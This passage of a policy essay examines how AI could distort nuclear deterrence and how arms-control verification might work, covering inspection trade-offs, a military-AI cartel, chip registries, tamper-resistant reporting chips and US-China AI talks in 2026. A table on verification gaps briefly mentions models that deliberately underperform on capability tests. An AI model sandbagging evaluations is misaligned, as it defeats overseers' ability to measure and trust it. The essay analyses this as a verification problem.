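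Both accounts could be largely right if air force commanders took precautions that the Politburo never discussed. In that case a deliberate Soviet attack was unlikely, since only the top political leaders could release the nuclear codes. The danger was that the United States might have reacted to the precautions. If Perroots had recommended a higher alert, Soviet commanders would have seen American forces preparing for war during an exercise they already distrusted.

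### Why fear leads to alerts more often than attacks

In both cases false beliefs changed how governments armed and how quickly they could fire, but did not lead them to attack. A simple example suggests why. Suppose a state measures its losses on a scale from 0 to 100. If a rival attacks first, the state will lose 100 when its missiles are easy to find, but only 75 when enough of them can survive to make the rival hold back part of its attack. If the state strikes first, it will lose 60.

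A state that thinks its missiles are easy to find should strike first only if it puts the chance of an attack above 60%. If it thinks they would survive, the threshold is 80%. A false belief that its missiles are vulnerable therefore makes a first strike more tempting, but the state would still have to believe that an attack was probably coming before striking. Nothing in the evidence from 1983 suggests that Soviet leaders thought an attack that likely.

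Now suppose the state loses 1 by keeping its missiles on permanent alert, but the alert would reduce its loss in an attack from 100 to 75. Because the alert saves 25 if an attack comes, it is worthwhile if the state thinks the chance of an attack is more than 4%. In 1980, Soviet submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours. By the middle of the decade, the Soviet Navy had cut this to 20 minutes. Such measures may protect a force against surprise, but they leave less time to discover that an alarm is false.

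Both scares ended peacefully, but that does not prove that false beliefs about the nuclear balance are safe. If each scare had carried a 10% risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war both times would still have been 81%.

### A mistaken belief that AI can find missiles

If a state wrongly concluded that its rival's AI could track its submarines and missile trucks, it would be overestimating the rival's technology, as in the missile gap, and would fear for its ability to retaliate, as in the early 1980s. Judging by that history, it would probably disperse its forces, shorten launch times and build more weapons, and its rival might mistake these steps for preparations to attack. The state's reaction would depend little on whether AI could really disarm a nuclear power.

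The mistake would be harder to correct than the missile gap was. Corona could settle that argument because intercontinental missiles needed launch pads, which were visible from space. Satellites can still count the radar satellites, ships and large drones that a tracking system would need, and those counts help put some limit on estimates of what the system could do. But satellites cannot photograph the software that picks out a missile truck from thousands of radar images. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are often nearly identical. Drones that monitor crops, for example, could switch to battlefield reconnaissance with few changes. A worried government could mistake ordinary commercial work for part of a plan to find its missiles, much as the KGB misread an appeal for blood donors.

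Secrecy would make false beliefs even harder to correct. Gilpatric could announce American superiority without weakening American forces, but a country that revealed how well it could track submarines would help its rival hide them. A country with a poor tracking system could also bluff, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, and its rival could not expose the bluff by counting launch pads.

A false belief could also form faster. Belief in the missile gap lasted about four years, long enough for the United States to develop a satellite that disproved it. An update could improve tracking software overnight, and a rival might assume a large improvement after a single impressive demonstration. In 1957, Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had a powerful rocket, and many Americans wrongly inferred that it would soon have hundreds. AI Frontiers notes that American commentators called the release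 of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 a "Sputnik moment".

In a crisis, leaders may have even less time to find a mistake. AI Frontiers expects manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance, to cut the time leaders have to decide how to respond from between 15 and 30 minutes to less than ten. It adds that during the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first days, then had time to reject them. Soviet planners feared having only eight minutes' warning, so very short warnings are not entirely new.

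Mueller thinks leaders rarely go to war knowing that they are taking a large risk, so he doubts that AI will make deterrence fail more often unless leaders come to see the world as much more dangerous. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces if its rival is already nervous. But he concedes that the US government has less influence on expectations about AGI than companies do, and companies attract investment by predicting dramatic results. Eisenhower had a similar problem in 1960. He doubted that there was a missile gap, but he would not publish his best evidence, and his opponents had an electoral incentive to say there was one.

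## Whether rivals can show each other enough to correct their estimates

A government that knows its rival has misjudged the balance of power can publish figures, let in inspectors or demonstrate a weapon, but the rival may use what it learns to fight better. Eisenhower did not refute claims of a missile gap, partly because publishing his best evidence would have exposed his spy flights. Sharing such information may be even riskier with AI.

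### Why inspections are hard to agree on

The world spent about 2.2% of its economic output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals that arm against each other could both save money by agreeing to limits. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals seldom do so, a puzzle much like Fearon's about war. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can give its rival enough access to prove that it is not cheating.

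The difficulty, they argue, is that inspectors learn other things too. A team checking an air base for banned missiles also sees where the fuel is and how strong the shelters are. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather attack.

Suppose A inspects a share i of B's military sites, and i is also its chance of discovering a secret weapons programme. B gains 0.3 by arming undetected and loses 0.2 if A catches it. B will keep the agreement if

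0.2 × i ≥ 0.3 × (1 − i),

which means that i must be at least 0.6. Suppose also that the two sides have an even chance of winning a war, that each would lose 0.1 by fighting, and that the agreement gives each of them half of the disputed prize. If seeing every site would raise A's chance of winning only to 0.6, war would never be worth more than 0.5 to A, and A could safely inspect everything. If seeing every site would raise it to 0.9, inspecting 60% of the sites would raise it to 0.74 and make war worth 0.64. A would have no reason to attack only if it had seen at most a quarter of the sites, which is too few to stop B from cheating. B could offer A a larger share to keep the peace, but it might prefer an arms race.

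In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing of military use beyond whether a country is complying. How much more they reveal depends on what the agreement limits. Plants that make the material for nuclear bombs are large, slow and few. Turning that material into weapons is quick and could happen at many military bases, so inspectors would have to see much more. A country with a free press and civilian-owned plants also has fewer secrets to lose than one in which the army runs the plants.

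The same trade-off arises when a state only wants to correct a false estimate. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.7 when it is really 0.5. Inspectors show A how strong B is, but they also find weaknesses that raise A's true chance to 0.6. If B knows what they saw, both governments put A's chance at 0.6 and can reach a deal. The inspection has removed a cause of war, but B must now bargain with a 0.4 chance of winning instead of 0.5. B may prefer to keep the inspectors out and hope that A does not attack.

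Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off contributed to the Iraq War. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies had missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, so a lack of direct evidence did not surprise them. In 2002 they concluded that the programmes were continuing, based almost entirely on presumption.

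Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most American and Soviet agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Negotiators accepted inspections in the rare cases where they thought the risk was small, as in the second round of talks on intermediate-range missiles.

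A lack of political will can also prevent an agreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both governments must be seriously open to a deal before anyone can usefully work out how to enforce it. In historical cases, it is hard to tell whether a lack of will or the fear of spying prevented a deal, because a government that does not want one can use the danger of spying as an excuse.

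### When to show a strength and when to hide it

Whether a state should reveal a secret weapon depends largely on how much of its effect the weapon would keep once the rival knew about it. Suppose a secret weapon raises B's chance of winning a war against A from 0.4 to 0.7, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A does not know about the weapon and will concede no more than 0.5 of the prize. B can expect 0.6 from a surprise attack.

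If B reveals the weapon, A will prepare for it. If this reduces B's chance of winning only slightly, to 0.65, both sides will accept any share for B between 0.55 and 0.75. A deal in the middle gives B 0.65, which is better than attacking. If A's preparations reduce B's chance to 0.45, a deal in the middle gives B only 0.45, so B does better by keeping the weapon secret and attacking. With these numbers, B should reveal the weapon only if the weapon would keep more than two thirds of its effect.

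A government can announce how many missile submarines it has without saying where they are. But if it reveals that it has secret access to a rival's air-defence network, the rival will block it. Many of the advantages that AI may bring, in cyberattacks, deception and planning, are more like the secret access than the submarines. States may therefore find it hardest to reveal the strengths that rivals are most likely to overlook.

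Hiding AI facilities protects them but makes rivals more suspicious. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller recommends measures that protect facilities without alarming rivals, or reassure rivals without making facilities more vulnerable. Spare computing capacity, for example, helps a country recover from an attack but poses little threat to others.

Openness can also be dangerous even when it gives a state a better understanding of its rival. Pruet and colleagues note that the state may become confident that it can win, or may discover a flaw in the rival's defences. And if AI can infer secrets from unprotected information, a host could no longer be sure how much inspectors could work out from harmless-looking maintenance records, and would have more reason to refuse access.

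### The arms control dead zone

In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. They build on their earlier work, *Dual Use Deception* (2023), on technologies with both civilian and military uses. A technology falls into the dead zone if its military and civilian versions look so alike that inspectors need deep access to tell them apart, and if it is part of so many other activities that this access would expose much else.

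Nuclear technology is easier to inspect than AI because it is largely separate from the rest of a country's economy and armed forces. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks. To check an AI model, an inspector might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. Because the same model might help to run a supermarket's deliveries and an army's supply lines, the inspection could also reveal military information.

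Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make other weapons harder to identify as well. A warship without a crew needs no living quarters, so a cargo ship with AI navigation and hidden missiles could look just like an ordinary cargo ship. Armed forces might also adapt commercial software for military use within hours, whereas past conversions took months.

The argument is stronger for models and software than for the chips and data centres that run them, which outsiders can count. The claim that verification must expose secrets also depends on the assumption that an inspector has to look at a model directly, which some technical proposals for verifying AI are meant to avoid.

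### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of trying to limit AI itself. Leading states and companies would form a cartel and agree on common standards. These might require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips, or use computers with no connection to civilian networks. Members would audit one another and share military AI with outsiders only if the outsiders followed the same rules.

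Policy can make two similar technologies easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground. This made the two easy to distinguish, although nobody had planned it for the sake of arms control.

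Companies might join for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year. Governments are also major buyers of AI and could refuse to buy military systems that did not meet the standard.

Under this plan, a watermark identifies a system as military, but an unmarked system could also be military. To rule that out, inspectors would have to search civilian systems, which would bring back the original trade-off. Distinctive hardware might also help an enemy find and attack military systems.

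The cartel would have little to withhold from outsiders. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that one dominant country could control AI, because AI lacks the bottlenecks of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories. A cartel would face the same difficulty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, their main precedent, can refuse to sell reactor equipment, but anyone can download an open-weight AI model that is only months behind the best.

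Vaynman and Volpe themselves say that the cartel could work only if secret advantages were small and short-lived, and if being first to AGI did not let a state eliminate its adversaries. They assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time and that breakthroughs will be fairly visible. The first assumption has held up so far, as Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones since the two wrote in 2025. The second looks weaker, because leading developers now use models they have not released and METR had to leave out much of its best evidence about Anthropic. The cartel is therefore most likely to work if AI is not decisive, in which case the danger is smaller anyway.

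Even in a successful cartel, rivals would mainly learn how many military AI systems each side had and where they were in use, but not how well those systems worked. A government could count its rival's AI-equipped drones correctly and still be wrong about who would win a war.

### Counting computing power

The simplest technical proposal is to track chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe an international registry of chip factories, powerful AI chips and large data centres. Officials would follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, and national intelligence agencies would look for unregistered ones. The registry would not require a new kind of chip.

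A chip registry would show roughly how much AI each country could train and run. It could correct a large mistake, such as the belief that a rival had ten times as many chips as it did. It would not show how efficiently the rival's software ran on those chips, or whether they were used for advertising or war planning.

It could also miss a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie warn that a government could let chips "go missing" and deny knowing where they went, as long as some chips really do disappear. If a country had five million AI chips and lost track of 1% each year through theft, breakage and clerical errors, 50,000 chips a year would be unaccounted for even if nobody cheated.

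The registry would also create a security risk, because a rival could use its list of data centres to choose targets. This may matter little for the largest sites, which are already visible in satellite images, but more for smaller ones that a country hopes to keep running during a war.

### Chips that report their own use

Aarne and Petrie's main proposal is to seal a second processor into a tamper-resistant case with each AI chip. This processor would record what the chip did and sign statements that outsiders could check. It could also stop the chip from running forbidden tasks. A developer could then prove that a data centre had trained no model above an agreed size, without showing anyone the model.

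Observers could also match each publicly available model to a reported training run. A model with no matching run would suggest that someone had trained it in secret. The method would miss models that a government trained on ordinary chips and never released, which are the ones a rival would probably fear most.

These chips could make the trade-off much milder, because the inspecting side would learn the answer to one question and nothing else, but that also means they would do less to correct estimates of power. If a chip confirms that B has stayed below the limit, A learns that B is keeping the agreement, but not how good B's best model is or what B's army does with it. B could agree to reveal more, but each additional answer would also give an attacker more useful information.

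Both sides would also have to trust the chips. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of secretly weakening two encryption standards, so China might expect hidden flaws in an American design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could supply a processor and that the device could lock if the two processors gave different results. They think this might raise the extra cost from about 5% to 10%.

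Officials would still have to check that factories had built the devices correctly. If they examine one device in every 1,000 and a cheater has tampered with n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999^n.

The chance that random checks find a tampered device is about 63% if the cheater has tampered with 1,000 devices, but only 0.1% if the cheater has tampered with one. Random checks would therefore be fairly good at catching a state that wanted to train a large model secretly, but bad at catching a thief who wanted to copy a finished model, since Aarne and Petrie think the thief might need only one compromised device.

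### Guarantees about the balance of power

States could also use such chips to promise that AI would not upset the balance of power between them. Aarne and Petrie describe seven kinds of guarantee, some of which would not need special chips.

| Guarantee | What rivals would learn about relative power | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the computing power or data used to train a model | The most that a rival can put into a declared model | Better algorithms |
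| A limit on all data-centre computing power | The most AI that a rival can run at once | Secret data centres and more efficient software |
| A limit on scores in tests of ability | The most that a rival's declared models can do | Models that do badly on purpose, and how widely the rival uses its models |
| Sharing the leading models | How good the rival's declared models are | Undeclared models and military plans for using them |
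| A veto over a rival's computing or new training runs | When the rival wants to advance | Work on chips that the veto does not cover |
| One shared international project | Nearly everything about the project | Secret national projects |
| A limit on forces such as drone fleets | How many weapons the rival has | Cyberattacks and better planning, which need few new weapons |

Limits on training would be among the easiest to check, but they would become less informative over time. Suppose an agreement lets countries A and B use the same amount of computing power for training, and each year A triples the efficiency of its software while B doubles its own. After two years, A will get 2.25 times as much as B from the same computing power (9 ÷ 4), though both have kept the agreement. Aarne and Petrie note that AI already appears to speed up progress in software efficiency, so the country with more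 computing power could use it to search for better algorithms.

Most of these guarantees address the fear of a coming shift in power more than disagreement about the present balance. That disagreement could even stop states from adopting the guarantees. Governments would have to negotiate which balance to preserve, and two governments that each think they are ahead will want to preserve different ones.

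Aarne and Petrie also consider a narrower promise not to develop technology that would undermine a rival's nuclear deterrent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did something similar by limiting missile defences. A treaty could fairly easily cover foreseeable technologies, but inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system to rule out unforeseen ones. By the time an unforeseen technology appeared, the country that had relied on the promise might be too far behind to respond.

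### Two national computing metrics

Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring a country's rate of AI output (National Inference Compute) and the time it needs to redirect its chips in an emergency (Compute Mobilization Latency). Rivals would learn more from the two metrics together than from either alone. Suppose country A can produce 10 units of output a day but needs 90 days to redirect its chips, while country B can produce 2 units a day and needs 5 days. By day 90 of a crisis, B will have produced 170 units for national use and A none. A will not catch up until about day 111, even though it has five times the capacity.

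The first metric depends on comparing quality, which rivals find difficult. A million pages of analysis from a weak model may be less useful than ten pages from a strong one. Pruet and colleagues also expect some advantages, such as deeper planning, to appear suddenly. If so, a small error in measuring computing power could produce a large error in estimating who would win.

The second metric is hard to observe before a crisis. A government could publish its emergency plans, but a rival would not know whether they worked. A full rehearsal would be more convincing but would look like preparation for war, as Able Archer did to some Soviet commanders. Neither metric would show whether officers knew how to use the output.

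### What remains of nuclear transparency

Until recently, New START gave the United States and Russia a regular way to check part of each other's nuclear strength. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which the host kept covered to protect their design. This was a good practical answer to Coe and Vaynman's trade-off because it revealed the number of warheads and little else.

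According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026. Satellite images can still show how many silos and submarines each country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries, so American and Russian estimates of their relative power may now diverge.

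The United States and China have never had a comparable arrangement. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no way to verify this and did not cover either country's AI capabilities or other military uses of AI.

### American and Chinese talks in 2026

In September 2026, shortly before Xi visited the White House, American officials proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But a White House fact sheet issued after the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The next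 exchange was due by November.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that neither measure includes verification or enforcement, and that neither would change the balance of AI power. She classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

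Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

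Trump and Xi also met President Putin in Shenzhen. The three declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" (News, *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions*, 2026). Their only agreement on reducing nuclear risks was to keep talking. Three days before the Shenzhen meetings, the United States had tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad, and China had objected. Such restrictions give Chinese companies another reason to hide their computing power.

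A promise of human control is hard to check and easy to interpret in different ways. An officer who approves a hundred targets a minute takes part in each decision but has little control over it. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a shared definition of human control, so that the United States and China could not use the same words for different levels of machine autonomy. Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on autonomous attacks against nuclear command systems. He took part in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and neither government has officially endorsed the proposals.

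The incident channel might stop a state from mistaking an accident for an attack, but only if that state has some reason to believe the message. Suppose an American AI system breaks into a Chinese military network, and Beijing thinks an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. Washington then reports an accident. If Washington would report an accident whether or not the break-in was deliberate, Beijing learns nothing. If it would do so after every accident but only half of its deliberate attacks, Beijing should lower its estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack from one half to one third. The AI system's records would be more convincing, but sharing them might reveal how the system works.

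One planned part of the dialogue could help the two countries judge each other's AI more directly. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If both used the same tests, each could interpret the other's published scores more easily, without either revealing its models' weights or training methods. Each would still choose which models and abilities to publish scores for, and neither government is likely to publish how well its best system can break into the other's networks.
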